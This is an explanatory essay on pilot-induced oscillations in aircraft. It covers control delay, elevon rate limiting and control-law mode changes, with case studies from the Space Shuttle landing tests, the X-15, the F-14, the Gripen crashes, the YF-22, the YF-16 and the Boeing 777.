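Riley and Miller (1980), in *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays*, reported a delay of nearly 0.8 seconds before the elevons responded in roll. Half a cycle of the roll oscillation lasted 0.83 seconds, so the correction came almost half a cycle late. A pilot who moves the stick and gets no response is likely to move it further, so the eventual response is also too large.

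The accounts differ slightly on what came first. Riley and Miller say that one wheel touched before the other and tipped the orbiter, and that the computer then locked out Haise's correction. NASA's evaluation says that the touchdown was level and that the ignored inputs had already led to very large roll commands. In both versions the lockout started the roll oscillation, and Riley and Miller report that NASA's analysts considered it the primary cause. The lockout may also have helped sustain the oscillation, since Haise was still making pitch inputs to hold the orbiter off the runway until the rolling stopped.

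To fix this part of the problem, NASA recommended that the control system always leave some capacity for both pitch and roll, and that the crew get a warning when the surfaces reached their speed limit. It changed the priority logic before the first orbital flight.

### What caused the oscillation in pitch

Roll control failed because pitch was already oscillating. The analysts identified four contributors to the pitch oscillation: delay in the control system, the position of the cockpit, the limit on how fast the elevons could move, and the demands of the task. They disagreed about how much each one mattered.

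The delay came from the actuators, the filters that kept the control system from making the shuttle's structure vibrate, and the time the computer took to sample and process each input (Powers, 1984, *Active Control Technology Experience With the Space Shuttle in the Landing Regime*). The computer read the hand controller 12.5 times a second, so it registered movements 0.04 seconds late on average.

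Teper and colleagues estimated the orbiter's effective delay at 0.264 seconds, excluding the pilot's own delay. They compared it with the YF-12, a jet that had flown the orbiter's approach and landing without trouble, although Smith and Berry had studied its own tendency to oscillate. The YF-12's attitude response was very similar to the orbiter's, except that its delay was 0.093 seconds. The difference of 0.17 seconds is slightly more than the extra delay that uses up a skilled pilot's margin in the crossover model.

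The cockpit's position made it harder to control height. The elevons move up to raise the nose, which reduces the lift on the wings, so the orbiter as a whole first accelerates downwards. The cockpit was close to the point about which the orbiter initially rotated, so a pilot there could not detect any vertical motion for about half a second, according to Powers. Haise could also tell little from the view, because the nose sloped away out of sight and a pitch change of one degree was hard to see. The delay and the poor view explain how two experienced pilots could miss an oscillation that lasted eight seconds.

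A pilot in this position runs two control loops, one inside the other. He wants a certain height, but height responds too slowly to the stick for him to control it directly. So he uses the height error to decide what pitch attitude he wants, and uses the stick to get that attitude. To correct height quickly, he has to control attitude even more quickly.

Teper and colleagues modelled both loops and found two matching oscillations in the recordings, one in pitch at 3.4 rad/s and a slower one in height at 1.9 rad/s. In the model, a pilot seeking the most precise height control moves into a narrow corner of the stable region. With his attitude gain fixed there, his height gain can vary by only about 15 per cent before the height loop becomes unstable at the upper limit or the attitude loop does at the lower. He can back off stably only by reducing both gains together, by the right amounts. The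 YF-12 had a much wider stable range, and its pilot could back off simply by controlling height less tightly.

The hand controller added another difficulty. Engineers had shaped its response so that small movements gave fine control and large ones gave disproportionately large commands. In the shaping that Teper and colleagues give for the later orbital version, a 10-degree movement commands about 2.8 times as much pitch rate as a 5-degree one, a 40 per cent rise in gain. That rise would leave very little of a pilot's typical gain margin of 1.5. Powers reports that in simulations the oscillation almost always became severe soon after it began to diverge.

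The main dispute was over how much the limit on elevon speed contributed to the pitch oscillation. Smith considered it central because it reduces the response and adds lag. He calculated that stick movements of 5 degrees either way never reached the limit at the frequencies that mattered, while movements of 10 degrees, about the size of Haise's, reached it at around 3 rad/s. This helps explain the good ratings from earlier flights, because a pilot who moved the stick gently would not have reached the limit. Teper and colleagues concluded that the limit played little or no role in the pitch oscillation. In McRuer's categories, their account is close to a Category I event, while Smith's is closer to Category II.

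The evidence favours Teper and colleagues on how the pitch oscillation began. Their model left out the speed limit and still produced both of the observed frequencies. Smith's own calculation also supports their account. It showed the pitch attitude lagging the stick by 180 degrees at about 3.5 rad/s, for movements of both 5 and 10 degrees, so the orbiter could oscillate near the observed frequency even without the limit. But because Teper and colleagues' model leaves out the limit, it cannot show how much the limit worsened the oscillation once Haise's movements had grown.

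### Varying the delay

To test the delay by itself, Riley and Miller programmed a moving-base simulator at NASA's Langley Research Center to simulate an orbiter with almost no control delay and no limit on elevon speed. They then added delay to the pitch and roll commands in steps of about 0.03 seconds. Their subjects were two astronauts (one of whom had flown Enterprise in the landing tests), two research pilots and a simulation engineer.

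The subjects followed another aircraft for 60 seconds instead of landing, keeping crosshairs on its tail pipe while it moved slowly up or down. The distance shrank from 183 to 91 metres during the run, so the target grew in the window. Riley and Miller hoped this would lead the subjects to raise their gain, as pilots do when they get close to the runway. In some runs the Langley pilots and the engineer also had to use a thumb wheel to hold a drifting tone at a constant pitch, which added to their workload.

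Oscillations appeared when the added delay was close to that of the real orbiter. More delay made them more frequent and worsened tracking, while less delay eliminated them. The simulated orbiter had no limit on how fast its elevons could move, so delay alone was enough to cause the oscillations. The experiment is better evidence that delay can cause oscillations than of the precise delay at which they would begin during landing, because it had only five subjects and the simulated orbiter was flying at 300 knots, far above touchdown speed.

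### Varying the task

Riley and Miller listed the requirement to land at a particular spot as only a possible, minor contributor to the oscillation. Later flight tests suggested that it mattered much more.

NASA used an F-8, a single-seat jet fitted with digital fly-by-wire controls, to fly shuttle-like approaches with different amounts of delay. *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing* (Powers, 1984) describes two kinds of landing. In the easy one, the pilot flew straight in and could touch down anywhere on a 4,600-metre runway. In the hard one, he approached in line with the runway's edge, began moving across to the centreline at a height of 30 metres, and tried to touch down at the 1,500-metre mark. Haise, quoted by Carney, said that five pilots made 60 landings in total.

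With a delay of about 0.2 seconds, close to the orbiter's, the pilots rated the same aircraft considerably worse in the hard landing than in the easy one. The sample was small, with sixty landings divided among five pilots, two tasks and a range of delays. But the pilots were landing a real aircraft, alone, and could not reset the run if it went wrong, although they could remove the added delay by pressing a button.

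The other flight tests used the Total In-Flight Simulator, a converted C-131 transport whose computers made it move as the orbiter would. A safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary. Haise reported 16 flights by eight pilots, five of them shuttle astronauts. In the first series, in 1978, flights using the predicted model of the orbiter reproduced the tendency to oscillate seen on the fifth flight. A ground simulator had largely failed to reproduce it in the landing task. Teper and colleagues quote the early report on the 1978 flights, which linked the oscillations to pilots trying to control the flight path tightly near touchdown.

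A later series of simulator tests evaluated revised control systems. Pilots had to correct a 45-metre sideways offset from a height of 30 metres, then handle a vertical gust of 4.6 metres per second about 15 metres above the runway. Powers considered this harder than any landing one could reasonably expect. The evaluators made it that hard because pilots familiar with the simulator could fly a normal straight-in landing with little sign of oscillation.

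These results fit the difference between the fourth and fifth flights. Engle and Truly let a fast orbiter land long on the fourth, whereas Haise tried to touch down on a line on the fifth, which required quick corrections to height that the orbiter's delayed response made dangerous. This compares only two landings, and the orbiter was also floating at an awkward moment on the fifth flight, but the flight tests produced the same pattern under more controlled conditions.

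NASA changed the shuttle's controls and landing procedure before its first flight to orbit. Powers reports in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities* that engineers doubled the stick forces, so that pilots would be more likely to notice when they made large movements, and added a filter that reduced the stick's gain during rapid back-and-forth inputs. The new landing procedure based touchdown on speed instead of a fixed point on the runway. In *Space Shuttle Flying Qualities and Criteria Assessment*, Myers, Johnston and McRuer (1987) examined six of the early landings from orbit and found that the pilots had paid more attention to speed and rate of descent than to where they touched down on the runway.

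## Why can a docile aircraft become uncontrollable within seconds?

Delay alone could have started the Shuttle orbiter's pitch oscillation, and the speed limit on its elevons may only have made it worse. In several other aircraft, a similar limit turned good handling into loss of control within seconds. The pilots had little warning, because the limit has no effect until a control surface is moving that fast.

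Rate limiting occurs when the pilot or the flight control computer commands a control surface to move faster than it can. The limit may come from the hydraulics or, as on the Shuttle, from software.

### From a smooth command to a triangular wave

A well-recorded case occurred on 8 June 1959, during the first flight of the X-15, a US rocket aircraft. Scott Crossfield was gliding it in to land with its pitch damper off when severe pitch oscillations developed during the landing flare, at about 3.3 rad/s, or one cycle every 1.9 seconds. The tail surface that controlled pitch could move at no more than 15 degrees per second, and the recording shows its position as a triangular wave, rising and falling in straight lines.

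Suppose the command to that surface swings smoothly with amplitude A at frequency ω. The command moves fastest as it passes through the middle, at a speed of Aω. At 3.3 rad/s, a swing of 3 degrees either way needs about 10 degrees per second, and the surface follows it exactly. A swing of 9 degrees needs about 30 degrees per second, twice the surface's maximum rate. The surface falls behind and keeps rising after the command has peaked, reversing only when it meets the falling command. Between the command's peak and that reversal, the surface moves in the opposite direction to the pilot's stick.

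If V is the surface's maximum speed, limiting begins at the onset frequency, V/A. The ratio of the input frequency to the onset frequency is

r = Aω/V

Larger movements and faster movements both raise r. At r = 1 the surface can just keep up.

Once limiting is complete, the surface always moves at speed V and reverses every half-cycle, which lasts π/ω. In that time it travels from −X to +X, so

2X = Vπ/ω, and so X/A = π/(2r)

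The aircraft responds sluggishly to the sharp corners of the triangular wave, so what matters for the loop is the smooth wave at the same frequency that the triangle contains. Its amplitude is 8/π² times the triangle's peak, which makes the gain of the surface

(8/π²) · π/(2r) = 4/(πr)

The phase lag follows from the moment of reversal. The surface reverses at height X, where it meets the command on its way down. If this happens at an angle φ after the command's own peak, then A cos φ = X, and

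φ = arccos(π/(2r))

At r = 2, the gain is about 0.64 and the lag is about 38 degrees. At r = 3, the gain is about 0.42 and the lag is about 58 degrees. As r increases further, the lag approaches 90 degrees.

Engineers call such a pair of formulas a describing function. It gives a gain and a lag for each input size, for a component whose behaviour depends on that size. Dietrich Hanke, an engineer at the German aerospace centre DLR, derived this one in a paper for AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995). AGARD was NATO's advisory group for aerospace research.

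The formulas hold once r reaches 1.86. At that value, the command is moving just faster than the surface can follow when the two meet. Below it, limiting is partial. Hanke found that up to r = 1.38 the surface falls behind in the middle of each swing but catches up by the peak, so it still reverses on time. Between 1.38 and 1.86, the reversal delay grows from zero to about 32 degrees. Klyde and colleagues compare the smooth waves instead of the peaks, and by that measure a small lag begins as soon as r passes 1.

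Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, examined how the X-15 would respond to commands of five sizes at the frequency of the oscillation. The describing function gives these values for the tail surface, with the lag also expressed as a delay:

| Commanded swing, either way | r | Gain | Phase lag | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 0.7 | 1 | 0° | 0 s |
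| 6° | 1.3 | 0.92 | 8° | 0.04 s |
| 9° | 2.0 | 0.64 | 38° | 0.20 s |
| 12° | 2.6 | 0.48 | 53° | 0.28 s |
| 15° | 3.3 | 0.39 | 62° | 0.33 s |

Most of the change occurs between swings of 6 and 9 degrees. An extra delay of 0.15 seconds eliminates a skilled pilot's margin, and a swing of 9 degrees adds more than that. Klyde and Mitchell found that, by standard measures, the X-15 handled well and was not prone to oscillate. Those measures assume that the response is proportional to the input, which is correct for small movements, but Crossfield's were large.

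### Why a little more stick can act like a sudden delay

In an ordinary feedback loop, a pilot who moves the stick 20 per cent further gets 20 per cent more response, with the same lag. Near the onset of rate limiting, the extra movement also increases the lag, just when the pilot is trying hardest.

The National Research Council committee illustrated this with an aircraft that pilots would rate as excellent. The effective time delay, including the pilot's, is 0.3 seconds, and the pilot is tracking tightly with a phase margin of about 25 degrees. The control surfaces are close to their limit, but the aircraft's behaviour doesn't show it. Then the task becomes slightly harder, and the pilot's movements grow by 10 to 20 per cent. The committee estimated that this could add 25 degrees of lag, which would use up the whole margin and leave the loop oscillating at about 3.5 rad/s.

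At 3.5 rad/s, that lag of 25 degrees (0.436 radians) adds a delay of about 0.12 seconds. The aircraft had contributed only about 0.1 seconds of the original delay, so its share has more than doubled. In the middle of a correction, the pilot is in effect suddenly flying a much worse aircraft.

The estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is at the alarming end. The describing function gives a lag of 25 degrees at about r = 1.7, so a pilot whose surfaces are just reaching their limit would have to raise r by about 70 per cent. A smaller increase is enough only if the surfaces are already partly limited. But r depends on the speed of the pilot's movements as well as their size, and a pilot under pressure usually increases both. Movements that are 30 per cent larger and 30 per cent faster raise r by 69 per cent.

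The example also leaves out the loss of gain, which by itself makes a loop more stable. When the committee included both effects in the crossover model, it found that rate limiting makes the loop unstable only if the pilot is already working with a phase margin of less than 20 degrees. The formulas above lead to the same result. A limited surface can sustain an oscillation only if

ωc · τ > π²/8, or about 1.23

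where ωc is the crossover frequency and τ the effective delay. That value corresponds to a phase margin of 19 degrees. The pilot in the earlier worked example, with a crossover frequency of 3.5 rad/s and a delay of 0.3 seconds, has a product of 1.05 and so remains stable, even after a large upset. He can raise his gain by 50 per cent before the loop becomes unstable by itself, but after a rise of only 18 per cent a sufficiently large upset will start an oscillation that doesn't die out. The further he goes beyond 18 per cent, the smaller the upset needs to be.

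Pilots tend to make this change. When the surface reaches its limit, the aircraft responds less than the pilot expects, and Hanke argued that the pilot instinctively raises his gain to recover the lost response. In one of his examples, a pilot doubles the size of his inputs to keep the same precision. This halves the onset frequency, so the limiting becomes more severe, and the loop amplifies motions near its resonance about two and a half times. Hanke noted that such calculations assume a steady oscillation, in which the pilot has time to adapt, but in flight the change comes too quickly for that.

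### The F-14 refuelling tests

The US Navy met this problem while testing a backup flight control module for the F-14 fighter. The backup could move the horizontal tail at only 10 degrees per second instead of 35, and the Navy wanted to know whether a pilot could still refuel in the air or land on a ship. According to an account quoted in the National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997), the test team recognised the risk of rate limiting and planned for it. The pilot would approach the tanker in stages, checking the handling at each distance, before putting his refuelling probe into the basket at the end of the tanker's hose.

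The aircraft handled well at every stage, down to about 1.5 metres from the tanker's refuelling basket. When the team went on to make contact, a pitch oscillation began at once. The pilot cut the engines to idle and opened the speed brakes, but by the time the probe came free, his aircraft was above the top of the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees. A chase aircraft 150 metres to the side had to manoeuvre hard to avoid a collision. The refuelling equipment was nearly torn from the tanker's wing.

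More detailed recordings of a similar event on a later flight showed that the pilot's pitch inputs had tripled in the seconds before contact. Until the last metre or less, he had flown in formation with the tanker's fuselage, where errors of a foot or so were acceptable. Then he switched his attention to the basket, which he had to hit to within inches, and made a large, abrupt input to reach its centre.

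The approach in stages gave no warning because the team varied the distance to the tanker, while the danger depended on how far and how fast the pilot moved the stick, which was almost unrelated to distance until the last moment. Suppose the formation flying took the tail surface to 80 per cent of its onset frequency (r = 0.8). There would be no limiting or added lag, and the aircraft would handle just as it did with the full 35 degrees per second. A threefold rise in input would then take r to 2.4, where the lag is about 49 degrees. With the normal limit, the same movement would have taken r to only 0.7.

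Testing in small steps works when trouble grows gradually, because a slightly worse result at one step is a reason not to take the next. Here every result before the last was equally good. The account the committee quotes blames the team's "naive reliance on incrementalism", which is a little harsh, since distance was the obvious thing to vary and the team had foreseen the hazard. It would have been safer to make the pilot's task harder while he was still well away from the tanker.

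For a related reason, computer simulations can miss the danger if they start near steady flight. In *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017) studied systems that settle after any small disturbance but can also sustain a large oscillation. However often an engineer simulates small disturbances, they die out, so the engineer has to start from a suitable large disturbance to find the oscillation. Andrievsky and colleagues found such an oscillation in a model of an unstable aircraft with an automatic stabiliser and an elevator that could move no faster than 10 degrees per second. They also applied the method to the X-15 with a simulated pilot.

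They also warn that the describing function method has no strict mathematical justification in general, and that in some known cases it predicts an oscillation that does not exist or misses one that does. The approximation is sound for the surface alone. Klyde and colleagues compared it with a detailed simulation of a rate-limited actuator and found a close match under heavy limiting, though it slightly underestimated the lag under moderate limiting.

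### The two Gripen crashes

The JAS 39 Gripen uses the same control surfaces to stay stable and to manoeuvre. A fly-by-wire computer moves them continually to hold the aircraft steady, but they can only move so fast. If the pilot's commands use all of that speed, the computer can no longer stabilise the aircraft. Saab, the manufacturer, lost one Gripen in 1989 and another in 1993, and this rate limiting played a large part in both crashes. Two Saab flight control specialists, Per-Olov Elgcrona and Erik Kullberg, described the accidents at the AGARD workshop.

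The first Gripen crash began with sideways turbulence. The control system made the aircraft very sensitive in roll, and the pilot could command full control with only slight movements of the small stick. Once the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, an oscillation developed in roll and then in pitch. Saab's specialists called this a design error, because the company had known before the flight that the design was sensitive but had not changed it in time.

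The fix reduced the gain, which also made the aircraft less agile at low speed. Saab then mapped the combinations of pitch and roll inputs that would bring the control surfaces to their limit, allowing for gusts. It typically examined about 1,000 landings when it evaluated a version of the control system. With the map and the landings, Saab could measure how far the aircraft stayed from what the specialists called the "cliff edge".

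Later in the test programme, Saab changed the system again to recover some of the lost agility. Its engineers found that full pitch and roll inputs together could now saturate the control surfaces and make the aircraft depart from controlled flight. The company decided to keep flying because only a few aircraft were involved and they would fly under closely controlled conditions. It accepted that the production aircraft needed a solution and had defined one some months before the second crash.

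That crash happened in front of the crowd at the Stockholm Water Festival. The pilot rolled sharply to bring the wings level before accelerating past the spectators. His input drove the control surfaces to the limit of their travel and, shortly afterwards, to their maximum speed. The aircraft rolled further than he expected, so he reversed the stick, again demanding full travel from the surfaces, and faster than they could move. The automatic stabilisation stopped working effectively. According to Saab's analysis, the effective delay between pitch stick input and pitch acceleration rose from less than 100 milliseconds before the event to around 800 milliseconds during it. The nose pitched up to a high angle, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. Neither he nor anyone on the ground was hurt.

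With a delay of 0.8 seconds, any pilot who tried to correct the error continuously would fail. Even for a pilot who reacts instantly, the crossover formula gives a stability limit of about 2 rad/s, well below the 3.5 rad/s of ordinary tight tracking. The aircraft first oscillated in roll and finally diverged in pitch.

This account comes from the manufacturer, but it is hardly self-serving, since Saab's specialists conceded that the company had found the weakness and drawn the wrong conclusions from it. Saab had assumed that full stick in both axes was an extreme case that a careful pilot would avoid, but one brisk roll at an air show started a sequence that led to it. Saab later changed the software so that the control surfaces reverse almost as soon as the pilot's command does.

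### Limits the pilot cannot feel

None of these pilots could tell from the stick that the surfaces had reached their limit, as pilots could on some older aircraft with hydraulic controls. In those aircraft, the stick opened a valve that admitted fluid to the actuator, and when the valve reached its stop, the stick became stiff or would not move further. According to the National Research Council committee, this typically kept the surface within about 2 degrees of the position the stick commanded, because the pilot could not move the stick far ahead of the surface.

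Later mechanical systems let the valve travel beyond the point of full flow, which removed the cue. A fly-by-wire stick has no physical connection to the surface and moves freely even when the surface is lagging, so the pilot can detect the lag only from the aircraft's failure to respond as commanded. The committee attributed the second Gripen crash at least partly to this loss of connection, which leads pilots to make inputs that would seem unreasonable if they knew the state of the surfaces. Engineers could give a fly-by-wire stick artificial forces or movements that reflect the position of the surfaces.

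Even a pilot who could feel the surfaces would not always know what had happened to his command. In the Tornado, a European strike aircraft, tail surfaces called tailerons control both pitch and roll. During a low flight in terrain-following mode, a Tornado pilot misread two autopilot actions. He switched the autopilot off and immediately counteracted them, and an oscillation developed in which the tailerons reached their maximum speed. The aircraft was also rolling slowly. He moved the stick to stop the roll, but the control system gave priority to pitch, as the Shuttle's did, and did not pass his roll command to the tailerons.

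The pilot may have been making the right correction in roll, but the roll continued. The aircraft oscillated in both axes until he began searching the control panel for a switch, which took him out of the control loop. The rule giving pitch priority over roll had some justification, since an aircraft close to the ground needs pitch control urgently. But it meant that a large pitch movement could remove the pilot's control of roll without alerting him.

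### Does rate limiting start the oscillation?

Rate limiting appears in the recordings of nearly every severe pilot-induced oscillation, but this does not show that rate limiting started the oscillations. A large oscillation from any cause requires large, fast surface movements, which will eventually reach the limit. Many engineers held that excessive lag in the aircraft starts the oscillation and that rate limiting only makes it worse once it has grown.

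The National Research Council committee thought that view relied too much on analogy with simpler systems. It also thought engineers had paid too little attention to rate limiting as an initiating cause despite "compelling evidence", and its main example was the F-14. But the committee admitted that how rate limiting leads to a severe oscillation was neither well documented nor well understood.

The best evidence on this question comes from flight tests that changed the limit and left the rest of the aircraft alone. In 1997, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School ran a project called HAVE LIMITS. Three pilots flew nine sorties in the NT-33A, the same variable-response jet that Bjorkman had used, and followed pitch and roll commands on a head-up display. The students tested three simulated aircraft, each with seven speed limits on the elevator, from 157 degrees per second down to 10.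 Klyde and Mitchell report the results:

| Simulated aircraft | Effect of a lower speed limit |
|---|---|
| Naturally stable, quick response | No pilot reported an oscillation, even at 10° per second |
| The same, with a filter that slowed the response | The tendency to oscillate increased as the limit fell |
| Naturally unstable, made to respond like the first by automatic control | At least one growing oscillation at every reduced limit |

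A moderate rate limit improved the first aircraft's ratings because its response had been slightly abrupt. A limit of 10 degrees per second made the handling worse but did not cause a pilot-induced oscillation, so severe rate limiting is not enough by itself to cause one.

When its elevator could move freely, the unstable aircraft felt much the same to the pilots as the first one. In the recorded run without an added rate limit, the elevator moved more slowly than 20 degrees per second over 90 per cent of the time. Yet when the students set the limit at 20 degrees per second, the aircraft became unflyable because it occasionally needed faster movements. All three pilots gave it a 10, the worst Cooper-Harper rating. When the elevator reached its rate limit, the pilot had to cope with added lag and an airframe that the computer was no longer stabilising. The Gripen over Stockholm had the same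 two problems.

Klyde and Mitchell conclude that rate limiting can cause an oscillation, result from one, or occur without one. HAVE LIMITS had only three pilots, but it directly supports the claims that rate limiting can cause an oscillation and can occur without one. Rate limiting also fits as the cause in the X-15, whose ordinary response showed no tendency to oscillate. It fits better as a result in the Shuttle, because models of the Shuttle oscillated without any limit on elevon speed. The old dispute seems to have arisen partly because each side generalised from different aircraft. In a sluggish aircraft, the lag can start the oscillation before the surfaces reach their rate limit, whereas reaching that limit can itself start the oscillation in an aircraft that depends on its computer for stability.

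The pilot's technique also matters. In a later ground simulation, seven pilots flew the unstable aircraft with a reduced speed limit. Six of them got into growing oscillations and gave it a rating of 10. The seventh flew it twice without reaching the limit, because he controlled it the least tightly. Klyde and Mitchell point out that if he had been a manufacturer's chief test pilot, his experience might have persuaded the company to build the aircraft.

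## What happens when the aircraft changes its response and the pilot does not?

In the F-14 and the Gripen, the aircraft's response changed because the pilot commanded the control surfaces to move faster than they could. A fly-by-wire computer can also change the response by switching to a different rule for interpreting stick inputs, perhaps after a routine action such as raising the landing gear. If the pilot keeps using the technique that suited the old response, the loop can become unstable.

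### The YF-22 accident

On 25 April 1992 a YF-22, the prototype of the US Air Force's F-22 fighter, returned to Edwards Air Force Base from a test flight and made two low approaches for photographs. After the first, the pilot applied full power without afterburner, raised the landing gear and flew round again. After the second, he used afterburner, and when he raised the gear at about 40 feet (12 metres), the nose began to swing up and down. After four or five swings the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot got out safely, but the accident destroyed the aircraft.

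The National Research Council committee gives the frequency as 0.67 Hz, so the oscillation lasted between six and seven and a half seconds. The horizontal tail could move at up to 60 degrees per second, which would take it through 45 degrees in half a cycle. Its recorded swing was about 40 degrees, so it was moving at full speed almost throughout. The engine nozzles, which tilted to help pitch the aircraft, had also reached their maximum speed.

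The pilot at first thought something had failed, but investigators found no malfunction. When the gear came up, the flight control computer had automatically switched to a steeper pitch command gradient, so the same stick movement commanded a faster pitching motion. An unexpected change of gradient is hard for a pilot to distinguish from a fault, because in both cases a familiar stick movement produces an unfamiliar response. This pilot had also raised the gear on the previous go-around without trouble.

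The steep gradients arose because engineers had tuned the thrust vectoring, which tilts the engine nozzles, for flight at high altitude with the nose at a steep angle to the airflow. They had made the nose-down response especially strong so that the pilot could recover quickly after a stall. They had not designed or analysed the control system for low, slow flight with thrust vectoring on. The test procedures required vectoring to be off at low altitude, but the test team did not comply.

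Dornheim (1992), in *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash*, reported that Air Force investigators had concluded the aircraft was in a condition very prone to pilot-induced oscillation. Standard calculations supported this conclusion, but the committee noted doubts about them because rate limiting had distorted the flight data they used. Piloted simulators later failed to reproduce the event. The change of gradient is the accepted trigger, but it is less clear how much of the instability came from the gradient itself and how much from the lag that followed once the control surfaces reached their rate limit.

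### How a steeper response uses up the gain margin

A stick's response often steepens even when the mode doesn't change. Almost all fly-by-wire aircraft use gain shaping like that of the Shuttle's hand controller, which makes the response shallow near the centre and steeper further out, so that full stick still commands full deflection.

Suppose the slope is K₁ for stick movements up to a size a, and K₂ beyond that. A movement that peaks at A, where A is larger than a, commands K₁a + K₂(A − a). Dividing by K₁A gives the pilot's new effective gain as a multiple of the gain near the centre:

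G = k − (k − 1)a/A, where k = K₂/K₁

A pilot who is tracking tightly has a gain margin of about 1.5, so the loop becomes unstable when G exceeds 1.5. The National Research Council committee took k = 3 as a typical moderate value. In that case

3 − 2a/A = 1.5, and so A = 4a/3

For example, suppose the slope triples beyond 6 millimetres of stick movement. Moving the stick 6 millimetres commands 6 units of response, and moving it 8 millimetres commands 6 + (3 × 2) = 12 units. A third more stick movement has doubled the command and raised the gain by 50 per cent, and any larger movement makes the loop unstable. If the slope only doubles, the pilot can move the stick 12 millimetres before reaching that limit. If the slope rises by less than half, no stick movement uses up the margin.

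The 4a/3 threshold is somewhat pessimistic because it uses only the gain at the peak of the movement, while a smooth swing spends part of each cycle in the shallow region. The describing function for this kind of slope accounts for that and gives a threshold of about 1.6a. With either threshold, a pilot who is already near the steeper slope doesn't need to move the stick much further to lose the margin.

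Unlike rate limiting, a steeper gradient adds no lag of its own. It makes the aircraft respond more than the pilot expects, rather than less, and he has to correct the excess with a stick that is still too sensitive. In the YF-22, the steeper gradient led to rate limiting because relatively small stick movements brought the tail close to its maximum speed, and larger corrections then demanded more than that.

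A pilot can avoid the steep response that gain shaping produces by making smaller movements, which return the stick to the shallow region. That may not work after a mode change, which can steepen the response to small movements as well. If the computer raises the whole slope by more than half, a pilot-aircraft loop with a gain margin of 1.5 becomes unstable at once, whatever the size of the pilot's inputs.

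### The YF-16 at lift-off

The YF-16, the prototype of another US fighter, had a strongly shaped roll response, which its pilot first felt as the wheels left the ground. On 20 January 1974, the test pilot Phil Oestricher was to accelerate along a runway at Edwards and stop. *What A Wonderful Airplane* (Stout, 1992) quotes him as saying that few people knew the plan also included lifting the aircraft a couple of feet off the runway.

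The stick hardly moved and measured the force the pilot applied. The formula in *Analysis of a Lateral Pilot-Induced Oscillation Experienced on the First Flight* (Smith, 1979) gives a commanded roll rate of 4.5 degrees per second for a force of one pound (4.4 newtons) and 48 degrees per second for four pounds. The response per pound was therefore 2.7 times as large at four pounds as at one. About seven pounds commanded the maximum roll rate, and the recordings show Oestricher using considerably more.

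At about 130 knots he raised the nose and made small sideways inputs to test the roll response. The aircraft did not roll because its main wheels were still on the runway. He raised the nose slightly further, and the aircraft lifted off with its left wing dropping. When he corrected to the right, it began to roll from side to side at 0.67 Hz, banking about 15 degrees each way, and Smith counted 12 cycles.

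The right tail surface struck the runway, and the aircraft bounced several times and drifted off its heading. Oestricher judged that he could no longer keep it on the runway, so he added power and took off. In the air he did not have to hold the wings as precisely level, and he made as few inputs as possible. He landed six minutes after takeoff.

Lift-off had changed the thrust as well as the roll response. A wiring mistake made the engine nozzle close when the weight came off the wheels. This roughly doubled the idle thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating with the throttle at idle.

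In his report, Oestricher blamed the sensitivity of the roll control, and the success of the repair supports him. He did not say that feeling no response on the ground had made him ready to push harder in the air. General Dynamics, the manufacturer, reduced the gain for taxiing, take-off and landing, so that four pounds of force commanded a roll rate of less than 7 degrees per second. Smith calculated that a pilot would now need at least three times as much gain to make the aircraft oscillate. Oestricher made the first planned flight on 2 February without a recurrence. Lift-off triggered the oscillation, but even a pilot who knew the original response perfectly would have had very little room for error close to the ground.

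### A Boeing 777 on the runway

Part of the problem with the Boeing 777, a large airliner, was a control law that did not change soon enough. During a test landing on 24 July 1994, the speedbrakes, wing panels that reduce lift, deployed automatically after touchdown and made the aircraft drop and pitch nose-down. The pilot pulled back, the nose rose too far, and he pushed forward. The cycle repeated twice more at 0.40 Hz, with the elevators reaching their speed limit, until the other pilot intervened and the nose wheel met the runway. Something similar happened later that day after the crew deployed the speedbrakes by hand.

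The normal control law included an integrator, whose output took time to reverse when the pilot reversed the input. During landing, the law stayed in its in-air form until the nose dropped below a set angle, so the pilot was lowering the nose with a control law meant for flight after the main wheels were already on the runway.

Boeing's engineers then had a pilot capture and hold a chosen pitch attitude while rolling along the runway, a task that required high gain from the pilot. In the normal mode, he got into a small oscillation and found the attitude extremely difficult to capture. The simpler secondary mode linked the control column more directly to the elevators and had no such integrator. In that mode, the task was much easier and he had no unintended oscillations. The engineers reduced the integrator's gain from 8 to 3 at touchdown, and control in the normal mode improved significantly.

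The engineers changed the control law but kept the aircraft and the task the same, so this comparison is better evidence of a cause than an accident recording. The National Research Council committee concluded that the integrator was the main cause of the instability and that the jolt from the speedbrakes turned a mild tendency into a full oscillation.

Switching modes is therefore sometimes necessary. The 777 needed a stronger change at touchdown than its designers had provided, whereas the YF-22 made a change that was wrong for its height and speed. Engineers usually introduce such changes to improve handling in a particular phase of flight. The committee considers it a problem that a computer may switch modes according to conditions the pilot does not know about. With enough modes, a pilot may be unable to understand the whole system. Pilots therefore form a working idea of the aircraft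 from ordinary flights, and that idea can be wrong in an unusual one.

### How quickly people notice and adapt

After an aircraft's response changes, the pilot may keep controlling it in a way suited to the old response. The committee called this "post-transition retention of pre-transition behavior". McRuer also counted transitions, in the pilot or in the aircraft, among the key sources of severe oscillations.

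Some retention is unavoidable, since nobody can adapt instantly to an unexpected change. *Pilot's Detection of Change in Aircraft Dynamics* (Patel, 2024) describes an early experiment that led to adaptation being divided into three phases: detecting that something has changed, identifying the change, and adjusting to it.

*Model of Human Operator Response to Step Transitions in Controlled Element Dynamics* (Weir and Phatak, 1967) presents a mathematical model that includes retention. It uses recordings from tracking experiments in which the simulated machine changed suddenly and without warning. In the model, the operator first continues with the old control strategy, then makes large stick movements to reduce the error as fast as possible, and finally settles into a strategy that suits the changed machine.

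The danger in the first phase depends on how the machine changes. If the operator keeps the old strategy, the loop becomes unstable when the machine's gain rises enough, when the stick's direction reverses, or when the stick goes from commanding rate to commanding acceleration with enough gain. In the last case, the machine's two integrations produce 180 degrees of lag, and the operator's delay adds more.

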